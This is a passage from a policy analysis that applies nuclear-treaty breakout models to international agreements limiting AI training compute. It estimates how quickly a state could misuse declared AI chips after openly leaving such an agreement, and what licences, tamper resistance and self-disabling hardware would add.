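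These cases support Acton, but there are very few. He counts six violators, and Eisenstadt lists five states that attempted a sneak-out and were caught. Only North Korea has announced that it was leaving the treaty. If 40% of all would-be violators preferred to break out openly, a group of six would still include at most one such state about 23% of the time, so the record can't rule out even a fairly strong preference for open breakout.

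The six cases were also not independent. Libya, Iran and North Korea all dealt with the Khan network, and North Korea helped Syria with its reactor. The count leaves out secret programmes that nobody has found and states deterred by seals or threats. The public learned of South Africa's successful programme because its government announced it in 1993. Shaw has a similar objection to Narang's sample, which includes only states that seriously considered building the bomb.

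The more serious gap is that none of the six was a great power. All had reason to fear attack, sanctions or the loss of foreign support, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how a state with nuclear weapons and a large economy would act. An agreement on AI chips would probably have to hold between such states.

### A model of the choice

A small extension of the deterrence condition can combine Acton's argument with Gambill's. As before, G is the gain from cheating, C the loss on discovery and p the probability of discovery, and discovery wipes out the gain. Let q be the chance that a state finishes an open breakout before others stop it, and K the cost of open defiance, which it pays whether or not it finishes. Then:

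- covert cheating is worth (1 − p) × G − p × C
- open breakout is worth q × G − K
- compliance is worth 0

In the table, G is 10, C is 20 and q is 0.5. K could be 6 for a state with a lot of trade to lose and 3 for a state already under sanctions. Better seals and inspections raise p from 0.1 to 0.5.

| Probability of discovery (p) | Cost of defiance (K) | Covert cheating | Open breakout | Best choice |
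|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 | 7 | −1 | Cheat in secret |
| 0.5 | 6 | −5 | −1 | Comply |
| 0.1 | 3 | 7 | 2 | Cheat in secret |
| 0.5 | 3 | −5 | 2 | Break out openly |

The same improvement in the seals makes the trading state comply and the isolated state break out openly. The isolated state switches from covert cheating to open breakout once p exceeds about 0.27, before the expected payoff of covert cheating turns negative at 0.33. Better seals can't make it comply, because open breakout is worth 2 at every value of p.

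The better seals still help other states in this case, because the isolated state now cheats in the open and succeeds only half the time. With the weak seals, it would have cheated in secret and succeeded nine times out of ten. This benefit depends on other states being able to stop open cheating. If q were 0.95, the state would be slightly more likely to succeed with the better seals than with the weak ones.

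Open breakout is worthwhile whenever q is greater than K ÷ G, which is 0.6 for the trading state and 0.3 for the isolated one. If the trading state were nearly safe from attack, with a q of 0.9, open breakout would be worth 3 to it despite its higher K. It would still cheat in secret if p were only 0.1, but would switch to open breakout once p passed about 0.23. Creep-out also raises q by shortening breakout time. An increase in q from 0.5 to 0.7 would raise the value of open breakout to the trading state from −1 to 1.

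These results depend on two generous assumptions. The first is that a state whose open breakout fails loses only K. If others also bombed its other industries, and the extra loss was more than 4, the isolated state would do better to comply.

The other assumption is that a state stops cheating once discovered. Suppose it could instead continue in the open, on the same terms as a state that had never hidden anything. Discovery would then leave the trading state with a loss of 1 instead of 20. Covert cheating would be worth 4.5 to it even if p were 0.5, and deterring it would require p above 0.91. North Korea did something similar in 2002, when it was accused of cheating in secret with uranium and then broke out openly with plutonium.

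### Secret preparation, open finish

A state can also combine the routes by preparing in secret whatever the inspectors aren't watching and then seizing the declared material at the last moment. Iraq planned something close to this. Soon after invading Kuwait on 2 August 1990, it began a crash programme to make a bomb from the highly enriched uranium in its two inspected research reactors at Tuwaitha. Iraqi officials later told inspectors that the deadline for extracting the uranium and converting it into metal was April 1991, according to an IAEA document. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that the plan was a response to the US-led military build-up in the Gulf.

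According to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*, Iraq intended to divert highly enriched uranium after the IAEA's routine inspection in November 1990. It had about 26 kg that was either unused or only lightly irradiated. The timing suggests that Iraq hoped to finish most of the work before inspectors returned and discovered the diversion, perhaps too late. The Washington Institute's *Iraq’s Nuclear Weapons Program* estimates that the project could have produced one or two weapons, no earlier than 1991. The coalition's bombing ended the project in the second half of January 1991.

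Iraq's plan is a partial exception to Acton's claim that violators avoid declared material. Iraq preferred a secret programme when it had years to work, but turned to its inspected fuel when it expected a war within months. It was also under UN sanctions for invading Kuwait by then, so it had less to lose by defying the inspectors.

The model can include this route. Suppose that seals give a 0.5 chance (p) of detecting secret diversion of declared material, but the chance of others discovering a hidden workshop is only 0.1. The workshop lets the state finish faster once it breaks out, which raises q from 0.5 to 0.9. If others discover the workshop, the state loses C. If they don't, it pays K and breaks out. For the trading state, the combined route is worth 0.9 × (9 − 6) − 0.1 × 20, or 0.7, compared with −5 for secretly diverting the declared material and −1 for an open breakout without preparation.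 If the chance of discovering the workshop rises to 0.2, the combined route is worth −1.6 and the state complies. Better seals on the declared material don't make this route less attractive, because the state leaves that material alone until it breaks out openly.

Other states therefore need to decide in advance which step they will treat as the start of a breakout. Eisenstadt would count moving highly enriched uranium to a site that inspectors can't visit, even if nobody has seen any work on a weapon. He argues that the usual definition focuses on making the bomb, and that evidence of this may come too late for an effective response. His definition would give other states more time, but it would require them to act while the evidence of intent was still ambiguous.

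## How quickly could a state misuse governed AI chips after an open break?

With AI chips, a state could start an open breakout without moving or opening anything. Suppose a government announces that it is leaving an agreement that limits AI training. It sends the inspectors home, and its data centres stop sending attestations. The chips stay in their racks with the power and cooling on, and the same engineers keep running them. In a verification-based agreement the chips only report what they are doing, so the engineers could start a forbidden training run the same day without breaking a seal.

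Declared uranium takes longer to misuse than governed AI chips. Even the uranium Iran had enriched to 60% needed about ten more days of enrichment, and then months of work to become a bomb. Chips need no such conversion, since a permitted training run and a forbidden one may differ only in size. They can also be reused. A bomb consumes its uranium, but a data centre that has trained one forbidden model can start on the next. In this respect chips are more like centrifuges, which do a certain amount of work per day. The 2015 agreement could limit Iran's centrifuges and its uranium separately, but AI training has no scarce raw material that inspectors could weigh.

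### How to calculate compute breakout time

Compute breakout time is the time a state needs to train a forbidden model on its declared chips:

compute breakout time = time to restore free use + training operations ÷ (chips × speed × utilisation)

The time to restore free use is how long the state needs to make the chips able to run forbidden work. It is close to zero if the chips only report, and could be much longer if they enforce limits or disable themselves. Training operations are the total number of calculations in the run. Speed is a chip's peak number of calculations per second, and utilisation is the share of that peak the run achieves.

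Public estimates put the largest training runs of 2025 at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, gives the speed of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chip as 990 trillion operations per second. At 40% utilisation, a state with 100,000 H100s could finish a run of that size in about 146 days, and a state with a million could finish in 15 days. A state that had secretly diverted 5,000 would need eight years, and most of the chips would probably wear out first.

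This result is illustrative and changes in proportion to each input. Scher and colleagues assume in their own estimates that chips train with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 handles twice as fast, and reach 50% utilisation. On those assumptions, the 100,000 chips would need 58 days. The 89 days the Security Council took over North Korea fall between the two results, so the choice of assumptions alone could decide whether a similar statement came before or after the model was finished.

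### Chip stocks and training runs in 2026

Several countries probably have far more than 100,000 chips. Analysts count AI chips in H100-equivalents, which adjust for speed. In January 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI put the world's total at more than 15 million, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. It also estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. These figures suggest that the United States has about 11 million H100-equivalents and China about 2 million.

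Training runs have grown too, but developers publish little about their size. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the compute used to train frontier models grows four- to fivefold a year. At fivefold growth, the 2026 equivalent of the run above would take 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations. The table uses the same speed and utilisation as before and assumes the state can use its chips freely from the first day.

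| H100-equivalents | 5 × 10²⁶ operations | 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 8 years | 40 years |
| 100,000 | 146 days | 2 years |
| 1 million | 15 days | 73 days |
| 2 million (roughly China's stock) | 7 days | 37 days |
| 11 million (roughly the US stock) | 32 hours | 1 week |

The last two rows are lower limits that no state would reach, because a government would have to take every chip from every company on its territory and run many different makes as a single machine. A very large data centre is a more realistic case. The 15 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's data drew a little over 10 gigawatts, so a one-gigawatt site could hold about 1.5 million. Such a site would need about ten days for the smaller run and seven weeks for the larger.

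Most sites are much smaller than Colossus 2, the world's largest data centre. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of its capacity. A run that took Colossus 2 ten days would take Horinger more than four months. A state with 2 million chips could therefore be weeks or months from finishing a run, depending on how many of them it could get to work together.

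National totals also don't show who controls the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* sorts chips by the home country of the company that owns them, which may build its data centres elsewhere. For a breakout, the chips that matter are those on the state's own territory, including any it could seize from foreign owners. Stocks also grow quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips it makes for Google, reached 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. That is about as much as China's whole stock at the end of 2025.

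### Models that already exist

The formula measures the time needed to train a new model, but a state may already have the model it wants. Suppose an agreement forbids using AI for cyberattacks or for developing more powerful AI. A state with a capable model on its own servers could start doing either as soon as it left the agreement. Its breakout time would be the time needed to regain unrestricted use of its chips, which is close to zero under a reporting-only agreement. Having the model is similar to Iran having uranium enriched to 60%, because most of the work is done before any breakout begins.

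Scher and colleagues' draft mainly restricts training, but they say an agreement would also have to control the use of any model that could cause catastrophic harm simply by running. As of August 2025, they thought running existing models would not obviously do much to speed up the creation of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Models have improved a great deal since then, so that judgement may be out of date.

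A state can also improve an old model instead of training a new one. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and allows only 10²³ for further training of models that predate the agreement. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations, and many of them are free to download. After an open break, 100,000 H100s could use up the 10²³ allowance in 42 minutes. In about three days, they could use a hundred times that much computation to train an existing model further.

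The same chips would pass the 10²⁴-operation limit for new models after seven hours. Scher and colleagues set that limit below the level at which they expected models to be dangerous, so crossing it doesn't mean the state has a dangerous model. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations is 500 times larger, so other states would still have most of the 146 days to respond.

### Shortcuts and delays

Better algorithms shrink that margin. Scher and colleagues cite research finding that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If this continued during an agreement, the 146-day run would take 49 days after one year and 16 after two. Some advances come in jumps. The same research found that the transformer, the design behind current language models, reduced the operations needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. The draft would ban research of this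 kind, which might preserve the margin. But a state planning to leave could develop better algorithms in secret, since a few researchers are harder to find than a data centre.

Growing chip stocks have a similar effect. Gan's model of a pause in AI development assumes that compute doubles every six months. On that assumption, a state that needed 146 days at the start would need 37 a year later. Gan measures the time a lagging country would need to catch up with a leader that has stopped. That time falls more slowly, because in the model quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of research. The lagging country starts six months behind but needs 12 months to catch up, because it makes much of its progress by learning from the leader and has less to learn as the gap closes. After a year of pause it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. If it had as much compute as the leader,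 it would need only 4.4 months at the start of the pause.

Gan models a secret advance. If it begins a year into the pause and the leader discovers it ten months later, the lagging country has already overtaken the leader. An open break would give the leader the full 8.6 months to respond. The figures are illustrative, and overtaking counts as success even if it is temporary. In Gan's calibration, a leader that kept to a 36-month pause would fall behind but still be first to build AI that outperforms top human experts in every field. How much the lost months matter depends on what a state could do with a temporary lead.

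Inspectors could slow a breakout by requiring slow connections between groups of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other and a very slow link to everything else. Such a group can run existing language models but can't take part efficiently in a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think data centres could do this with minor modifications to existing technology, which suggests that a state could also undo it fairly easily after expelling the inspectors. If rewiring took 30 days, the breakout time would triple from 15 days to 45 for a million chips, but rise by only about a fifth, from 146 days to 176, for 100,000. Such delays are most useful against the largest fleets because those fleets need the least time for training.

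The formula also covers only the final run. Developers first run experiments, and some of their runs fail. If this preparation took three times as much compute as the final run, a million chips would be busy for 58 days instead of 15. Foreign engineers might leave and suppliers might stop sending spare parts, but neither would necessarily stop a run of a few weeks.

A state that depends on imported chips would find it harder to keep misusing them over several years. Unlike seized uranium, AI chips typically last only a few years. If China left an agreement and lost access to foreign chips, it could use its existing stock at once but would struggle to replace it, since Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

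### Registering and gathering the chips

Scher and colleagues would give each party 120 days after the agreement takes effect to find every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, bring it into a declared facility and report the number, type and location of its chips. The party would update this register at least every 90 days and need approval before moving any chips. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft, published in May, keeps the 16-chip threshold and the limits on training.

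Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. On the draft's assumptions, sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² operations, above which a training run requires approval and monitoring. They would need two years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴ and a thousand years for a run of 5 × 10²⁶. A lower threshold would make secret training harder, but inspectors would have trouble enforcing it. Scher and colleagues think that sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that sites with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite hard to find.

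These rules work against a state that wants to stay in the agreement and hide some of its chips. A state that leaves openly would have its chips gathered in known facilities, and the largest of these would already be suitable for training. But other governments would know from the register how many chips the state had on the day it left, so they could calculate its breakout time, as they once could for Iran. They would also know which buildings to watch. One reason Scher and colleagues give for gathering the chips is that a few large sites are easier to monitor and disable.

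The draft also allows the United States and China, which would jointly run the agreement, to limit how many AI chips the world produces each year. The limit is meant to prevent a state from accumulating chips, leaving the agreement and then training superintelligence quickly. The draft restricts sales of chip-making equipment more tightly than sales of chips, because a factory can supply a state for many years after that state leaves.

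### Secret training over the internet

A state that stays in the agreement could try to train a forbidden model by spreading thousands of chips across sites that each fall below the registration threshold. The sites would train on different data and exchange model updates over the internet. The draft forbids such networks whatever the size of each site, but if inspectors found one site, its operators could deny that it was part of a network.

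MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a simulator for distributed training networks that extrapolates from published experiments to networks larger than anyone has tried. Because of this work, MIRI added a second limit to its draft. A cluster must now also register if its chips have more than 1,280 GB of fast memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s.

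The original rule counted only a chip's speed, so a site could hold 48 chips with a third of an H100's speed and the same memory. The new rule also counts memory, which limits the site to 16 of those chips. MIRI estimates that the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and requires five times as many sites. The network would need tens of thousands of sites, and technicians would have to visit each one. MIRI considers it highly unlikely that a state could hide this from whistleblowers, inspectors and foreign intelligence.

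That seems plausible, but it depends on the extrapolation and on how many chips the first inventory misses. Epoch AI estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents have been smuggled into China. If a state hid 290,000 chips and could use them as efficiently as chips in one data centre, it would finish a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations in about 50 days. The eight-year figure for secret cheating applies only if the state can hide no more than a few thousand chips.

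### Which studies consider a state that leaves?

Most of this research is about states that cheat in secret. Scher and Thiergart expect well-resourced governments to try to get round an agreement, and predict that their attempts "will likely be covert", for instance by spreading a run over many sites. They leave enforcement outside the scope of their report. In one of their methods, a data centre accounts for its chip-hours to show that too few are unexplained for a forbidden run. By the formula above, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations needs about 350 million chip-hours. Once a state expels its inspectors, all its later chip-hours are unexplained, so the method can cover only the period before the expulsion. MIRI's March 2026 *Summary* of the report still treats distributed training as the likely response to close monitoring of large data centres. MIRI's study of distributed training also deals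 only with secret evasion.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions about what states could do. It assumes that they can train large models across several data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that algorithms may improve quickly. It concludes that rules on data-centre computing are not verifiable today but could become so with a few years of serious work. The report defines verification as any process by which member states can assess each other's compliance, which excludes a state that has left the agreement. Its assumptions still matter for an open break, because if distributed training is nearly as efficient as training in one place, the state can combine its declared data centres, and the number of chips in the formula moves closer to the national total.

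In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) assumes that members of an agreement can't switch off one another's chips and comply mainly to protect their reputations. He recommends four months' notice of withdrawal, based on how long it takes to build a data centre. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest planned at gigawatt scale would take 12 months. If a rival outside the agreement bought enough chips for a large training run and began to build, a member could give notice and be free to resume its own work by the time the rival was ready.

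The notice period is therefore meant to help the state that leaves. The other states would care how quickly it could use data centres it already has, which they can't learn from construction times. If it had a million chips and obeyed the rules until its notice expired, they would have four months to respond, plus the 15 days of the smaller run. If it gave one day's notice, as North Korea did, they would have about 16 days.

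Scher and colleagues write that their methods for detecting covert violations "do not prevent overt violations", for which they rely on export controls, sanctions and, if necessary, stronger action. They acknowledge that letting existing chips remain in use may make breakout time too short. If the world dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them, a state might need a decade or more to rebuild what it needed, but Scher and colleagues chose the more permissive agreement to keep the benefits of existing AI. They are optimistic that "strong verification tools accompanied by political will for enforcement" would be enough to stop a rogue state.

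## What do tamper resistance and self-disabling add against a state that does not hide?

A million H100s could finish a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations in 15 days, but only if the state can use them freely from the day it leaves the agreement. It could do so if the chips only report. Manufacturers could also build chips that block forbidden work or stop working without permission. A state that left would have to defeat those mechanisms first, which would give other governments more time to act.

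### What a state can ignore

Tamper evidence adds no warning when a state openly leaves an agreement, because the state has already given notice. After that, intact seals are evidence only of what the chips did up to the last inspection, as the seals at Yongbyon were for the fuel.

Tamper resistance delays an openly cheating state only if the state must defeat the protected hardware to carry out the forbidden run. Chips that only report do not block the run, so making them more tamper-resistant would not delay it.

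Some kinds of tamper response also add nothing against a state that does not hide. Petrie and Aarne match the response to the purpose of the device. If the purpose is to keep data confidential, the device should erase its data and keys when someone opens it. Erasing the key that signs attestations would defeat a covert cheat, who needs to keep sending them, but a state that has expelled the inspectors doesn't need the key. The response harms that state only if the chip stops computing.

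When a state breaks out openly, tamper resistance and self-disabling matter only if they protect a mechanism that limits what the chip can do. That mechanism could be a rule the chip enforces, such as a cap on the size of a training run, or an operating licence, which also limits chips that nobody has tampered with.

### How a licence runs out

In the flexHEG design, the guarantee processor is the small separate processor that checks the AI chip's work. It could enforce an expiring licence in four steps:

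1. The parties approve an update, which may change the chip's rules or simply renew them, and a required number of approvers sign it. The approvers might be all members of a defined group of governments, or a majority of them.
2. The owner loads the update. The guarantee processor checks the signatures and rejects the update if too few approvers have signed it. Many devices also reject any firmware older than a version number held in secure memory, so an owner cannot go back to an earlier and looser set of rules.
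3. The update is valid for a limited time, such as three months. The guarantee processor measures this with its own clock, because a chip without a network connection has no other way to tell the date.
4. If a new update arrives in time, the period starts again. If none arrives, the guarantee processor blocks the chip. In one version of the design it sits on the only path by which data and instructions can reach the chip, so it only has to stop passing them on.

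Aarne and Petrie also propose a baseline ruleset as a fallback, so an expired update would not have to mean a dead chip.

When a state leaves openly, the other governments stop signing its licences. They don't need to send it a command, so the state can't escape by disconnecting from the network. Without a valid licence, it also can't use the models it already has, something reporting alone could not prevent.

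A chip can slow down instead of stopping completely. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of twenty mechanisms, describes a scheme from the research organisation RAND in which a chip drops to 1% of its performance when its licence expires. At that speed, a million H100s would need four years for the run instead of 15 days.

A state that can choose when to leave will do so just after a renewal, so this protection depends on the length of the licence. If the chips also enforce rules, the state can use the remaining time only for permitted work. But the licence may be the only restriction. Petrie and Aarne suggest that modified firmware on existing chips could require a licence at intervals, which the issuer could renew after seeing evidence of compliance. The state could then use the remaining time for anything. The table shows how much of the 5 × 10²⁶ run it could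 finish before the chips stopped, assuming the same speed and 40% utilisation as before.

| H100s | Time needed for the run | Three-month licence | One-month licence | One-week licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 146 days | 62% | 21% | 5% |
| 1 million | 15 days | All of it | All of it | 48% |
| 2 million | 7 days | All of it | All of it | 96% |

A three-month licence, the example in the flexHEG reports, would therefore not interrupt a state with a million chips. The licence would have to expire every day and a half to hold that state to a tenth of the run. With licences that short, any two-day failure in the renewal system would stop honest owners' data centres. Such licences would also give the approvers a great deal of power over one another, which affects whether states would want the agreement.

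A licence can also limit computation instead of time. Ansari describes a design by Petrie in which thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip each hold a usage allowance that shrinks with every authorised computation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block halts the logic it controls and the chip fails. This design needs no clock, and an owner gains nothing by leaving the chip idle. Petrie estimates that 10,000 such blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100. Ansari thinks the budget of about 40,000 transistors per block looks tight once designers add protection against well-equipped attackers.

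### Delay per chip and delay for the stock

Once the licence expires, the state has to defeat the hardware. How long that takes depends on whether it must unlock each chip separately or can unlock them all at once.

Suppose that the rules and the licence both hold, and the state opens enclosures by hand. It frees 1,000 chips a day and puts each one to work immediately. After t days it has 1,000 × t working chips, which have done 1,000 × t² ÷ 2 chip-days of work between them. The run needs about 14.6 million chip-days, so

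t = √(2 × 14.6 million ÷ 1,000) ≈ 171 days

By then the state has freed 171,000 chips. If it owns a million, it has not used the other 829,000, so a state with 200,000 would have finished on the same day. A delay in freeing each chip therefore removes most of the advantage of owning a very large stock. Shorter licences could do this only if they expired almost daily.

Self-disabling adds chip losses to the delay from tamper resistance. If half the chips destroy themselves when the state opens them, it gains only 500 working chips a day and needs 242 days. If nine in ten destroy themselves, it needs about a year and a half and loses almost 490,000 chips. At that loss rate, a state with only 200,000 chips would have opened them all after 200 days, with 20,000 working, and would need about 2.3 years in total.

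One flaw in the software or firmware may unlock every chip of the same type. Petrie and Aarne give an example from their own list of options, a chip that depends on firmware it can decrypt only with a key from its intact enclosure. A state would need to obtain a usable copy of that firmware only once, perhaps from a rogue employee of the manufacturer, to unlock all its devices.

| What protects a million H100s | Time to finish the run after an open break |
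|---|---|
| Reporting and tamper evidence only | 15 days |
| Enforced rules, 1,000 chips opened a day, no losses | 171 days |
| The same, and half the opened chips destroy themselves | 242 days |
| The same, and nine in ten destroy themselves | 541 days |
| Enforced rules, but the state finds a flaw after 60 days that frees every chip | 75 days |

The rate of 1,000 chips a day and the 60-day search are invented, and nobody can check them against public data. The order of the rows is more reliable than the numbers. A flaw that works on every chip would help a large state more than any plausible number of technicians, so the weakest piece of shared code may determine the breakout time, however strong the enclosure is.

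Enclosure size matters for a similar reason. Petrie and Aarne note that a larger enclosure holding many chips is probably quicker to design and deploy, because it doesn't have to fit closely around a particular chip. But an attacker who defeats one enclosure gets all the chips inside. If each enclosure held a rack of 72 chips and took no longer to open than a single-chip enclosure, the 171 days would shrink to about 22.

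### Practice and preparation

After an open break, the state can accept failed attempts and learn from them. It could ruin 10,000 chips, 1% of a stock of a million, to find out what works. If 60 days of this raised its success rate from one in ten to nine in ten, it would need another 180 days at 1,000 chips a day. The total of 240 days is less than half the 541 it would need without practice.

The state may also have practised before leaving. It could learn to defeat the protections on replicas, or on a few chips it had reported lost, and save the method until it expelled the inspectors. It would then not need to spend time searching for a flaw after the break.

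If someone finds a flaw while the state is still a member, the parties can include a fix in the next renewal, so an attack the state has kept in reserve may stop working. But a state that has left won't install fixes. Its chips keep the flaws they had when it left, and its engineers can work on them without a deadline.

The parties can make a shared flaw less likely when they design the chips. Ansari considers supply-chain compromise the more serious threat from states, because a back door inserted during design, packaging or manufacture spreads across a whole production run. Aarne and Petrie discuss several defences. Two blocs could each design and make a security processor to the same specification, and the device would lock down if the outputs differed. Each bloc could also build the enclosures for the other's chips, which would give it a motive to make enclosures the other can't defeat.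 They don't think this second idea would work for the guarantee processor, because a deliberate flaw in the licence mechanism might let one bloc restrict the other's chips. Redundant parts might raise the overhead from 5% to 10% of a chip's cost, which they regard as bearable.

### What it costs to make a chip destroy itself

Petrie and Aarne list three ways to disable a chip permanently. A charged capacitor could send a damaging surge through critical components. Circuits spread across the chip could switch permanently into a state in which it no longer functions. A third, more experimental option is a thin layer of reactive material that could burn out the important parts. The capacitor needs no change to the main chip, so manufacturers could add it to existing products. The switching circuits have to be designed into the chip from the start.

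All three can go off by mistake, and a chip that has destroyed itself can't be repaired. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 for an H100, false alarms that destroyed 1% of chips each year would cost the owner of 100,000 chips about $31 million a year. A large company could afford that, but it would be a grievance in any negotiation, and a malfunction in a rival's hardware might look like sabotage. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that owners would accept security that added 1–2% to costs in typical cases, 5% if regulations demanded it and 20% if leaders strongly supported it.

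### Is evidence enough against states?

Ansari argues for "tamper-evident assurance", on the model of the IAEA. He sorts attackers into commercial firms, well-resourced non-state groups, and states. Against the first two, he argues, protection should make evading the rules more expensive than obeying them. States can defeat the protection on individual chips, he writes, but editing or probing thousands of chips one by one is "economically implausible even for highly capable actors".

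Tamper evidence is more practical than self-destruction because it requires less from the hardware and states are more likely to accept it. Ansari points out that the IAEA works with the consent of its members and can't switch off their reactors from a distance. Countries that import chips would resist a mechanism that let the few chip-producing states switch those chips off. The flexHEG researchers thought that fully automatic checks on the device were unlikely to be feasible, partly because governments would see them as a violation of sovereignty.

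But Ansari is writing about a signatory, which has inspectors to fear, while Petrie and Aarne also want guarantees that hold after an open break. A warning like the one from Yongbyon would be much less useful for chips, because North Korea needed about five months to process its fuel and an owner of a million chips that only report tampering needs 15 days.

If Ansari is right that a state can't afford to defeat thousands of chips individually, then chips that enforce rules would hold up against an open break, and relying on tamper evidence alone would give up that protection. But the claim may be too optimistic. If opening a chip cost as much as buying one, freeing the 171,000 chips in the example would cost about $5.3 billion, which a government with $31 billion worth of chips could probably find. Much depends on the cost per device, which nobody has published.

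Tamper evidence is enough for an agreement whose members mainly fear secret cheating and could accept a rival leaving openly. If they could not accept that, they need hardware that disables itself, installed before the rival leaves.

### How far the hardware has got

Estimates from 2024 and 2025 put such hardware years away. In 2024, CNAS expected development to take 18 months to four years. Ansari cites its estimate that it would then take four more years until enough chips in use had the new protection, which would have meant some time between 2029 and 2032 if the firms had started at once. Barnett and colleagues at MIRI, whose assessment Ansari also cites, rated on-chip mechanisms at "low technological readiness" because there were no functional prototypes, but rated periodic inspection of data centres highly.

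In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne separately estimated how long it would take to build protection into the chip itself. They allowed one to four years to add it to all the leading designs and 2.7 to 3.9 years for new chips to displace the old ones in frontier development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work. They wanted some version by 2027, in time for the large data centres that companies planned to build before 2030, so they looked to components that others could add to existing chips. These components are available sooner, but may be easier for an attacker to separate from the chip.

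These were forecasts, and by April 2026 the main parts had made little progress. Ansari, reviewing publications from 2022 to 2026, classes on-chip counting of operations, flexHEG claims and hardware off-switches as technically plausible ideas that lack working prototypes. He places a licence that needs signatures from several governments lower, among concepts without a clear route to a product. A prototype related to flexHEG measures power use in detail, but these measurements don't prevent anything.

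Parts of the technology already exist in other products. As of April 2025, IBM and a company called Private Machines sold four devices with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the American certification for cryptographic hardware. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although someone had broken an older IBM device. None of them has to withstand the heat of an AI chip. The licence logic is similar to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that lets customers pay to unlock features already in their chips. Existing AI chips have secure start-up and can sign attestations, but according to a RAND report that Ansari quotes, these features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

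Tracking software has spread faster. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, introduced in 2025, covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips by 30 November 2026. The tool verifies which chips a customer has and where they are, providing another form of evidence.

The slow pace matters because the opportunity may not last. Ansari argues for acting soon because very few companies can make advanced chips, which gives a handful of governments the power to require protection on nearly all of these chips. China is spending heavily to make its own, and chips from a factory outside the agreement would not have a licence that could expire.

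### Exported chips and the Chip Security Act

Evidence also has limits when chips are exported without a treaty. An American company that sells chips to a data centre abroad can put a seal on each one, but someone has to be allowed to inspect it. If the host government cooperates, an auditor can visit, and a customer who has moved the chips risks losing future supplies. But a government that wants the seals and trackers off can refuse the visit and protect the people who remove them, and the exporter then learns only that the chips have stopped reporting.

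Private companies face real penalties. On 23 November 2026 the US Commerce Department put the Singapore data-centre company Megaspeed on its Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies named on it. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Megaspeed, a major Nvidia customer, had been accused of helping to provide restricted chips to China. The same penalty deters a government much less if it expects to lose access to American chips anyway.

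Congress is trying to improve the evidence through a bill. The first version, the US House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), would have required licensed exporters to promptly tell the Commerce Department if they obtained credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been the target of tampering. The requirement depends on somebody telling the exporter. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*.

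Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the reporting duty in that revised version. Within a year of the Act becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to issue a rule requiring a report whenever a security mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not gone to a destination of concern, including when there was evidence of tampering. The rule would allow a reasonable time for repairs. This reporting duty is better suited to an uncooperative owner, because a chip that stopped responding would have to be reported. Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" rather than random audits, which gives an owner time to move things before the auditors arrive. By her count, it could also take up to about four years for any enhanced mechanisms to become compulsory.

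The text has changed since. In June, Huizenga (2026) offered a version for the annual defence bill, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, in which the rule "may include" the reporting requirement. Huizenga also specified that nothing in the section directs the Commerce Department to require a kill switch or geofencing, or to mandate location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. The department could choose audits, attestations by a reliable company or software that estimates a chip's location from the delay in its replies. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) that the committee's version would need the equivalent of ten more full-time staff.

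Huizenga's text would require the department, within two years, to study ways of preventing tampering and estimate what it would cost someone to defeat them "at-scale". If published, that estimate would be a better basis for analyzing open breaks than the invented rate of 1,000 chips a day, although the department could keep part of its report classified.

By early December 2026 the Act was close to passing. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include it in the final defence bill, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. They said the text had changed little, but the final wording was not yet public, so it was unclear whether tampering would have to be reported. Both houses still had to pass the bill, though Congress has passed a defence bill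 every year for half a century.

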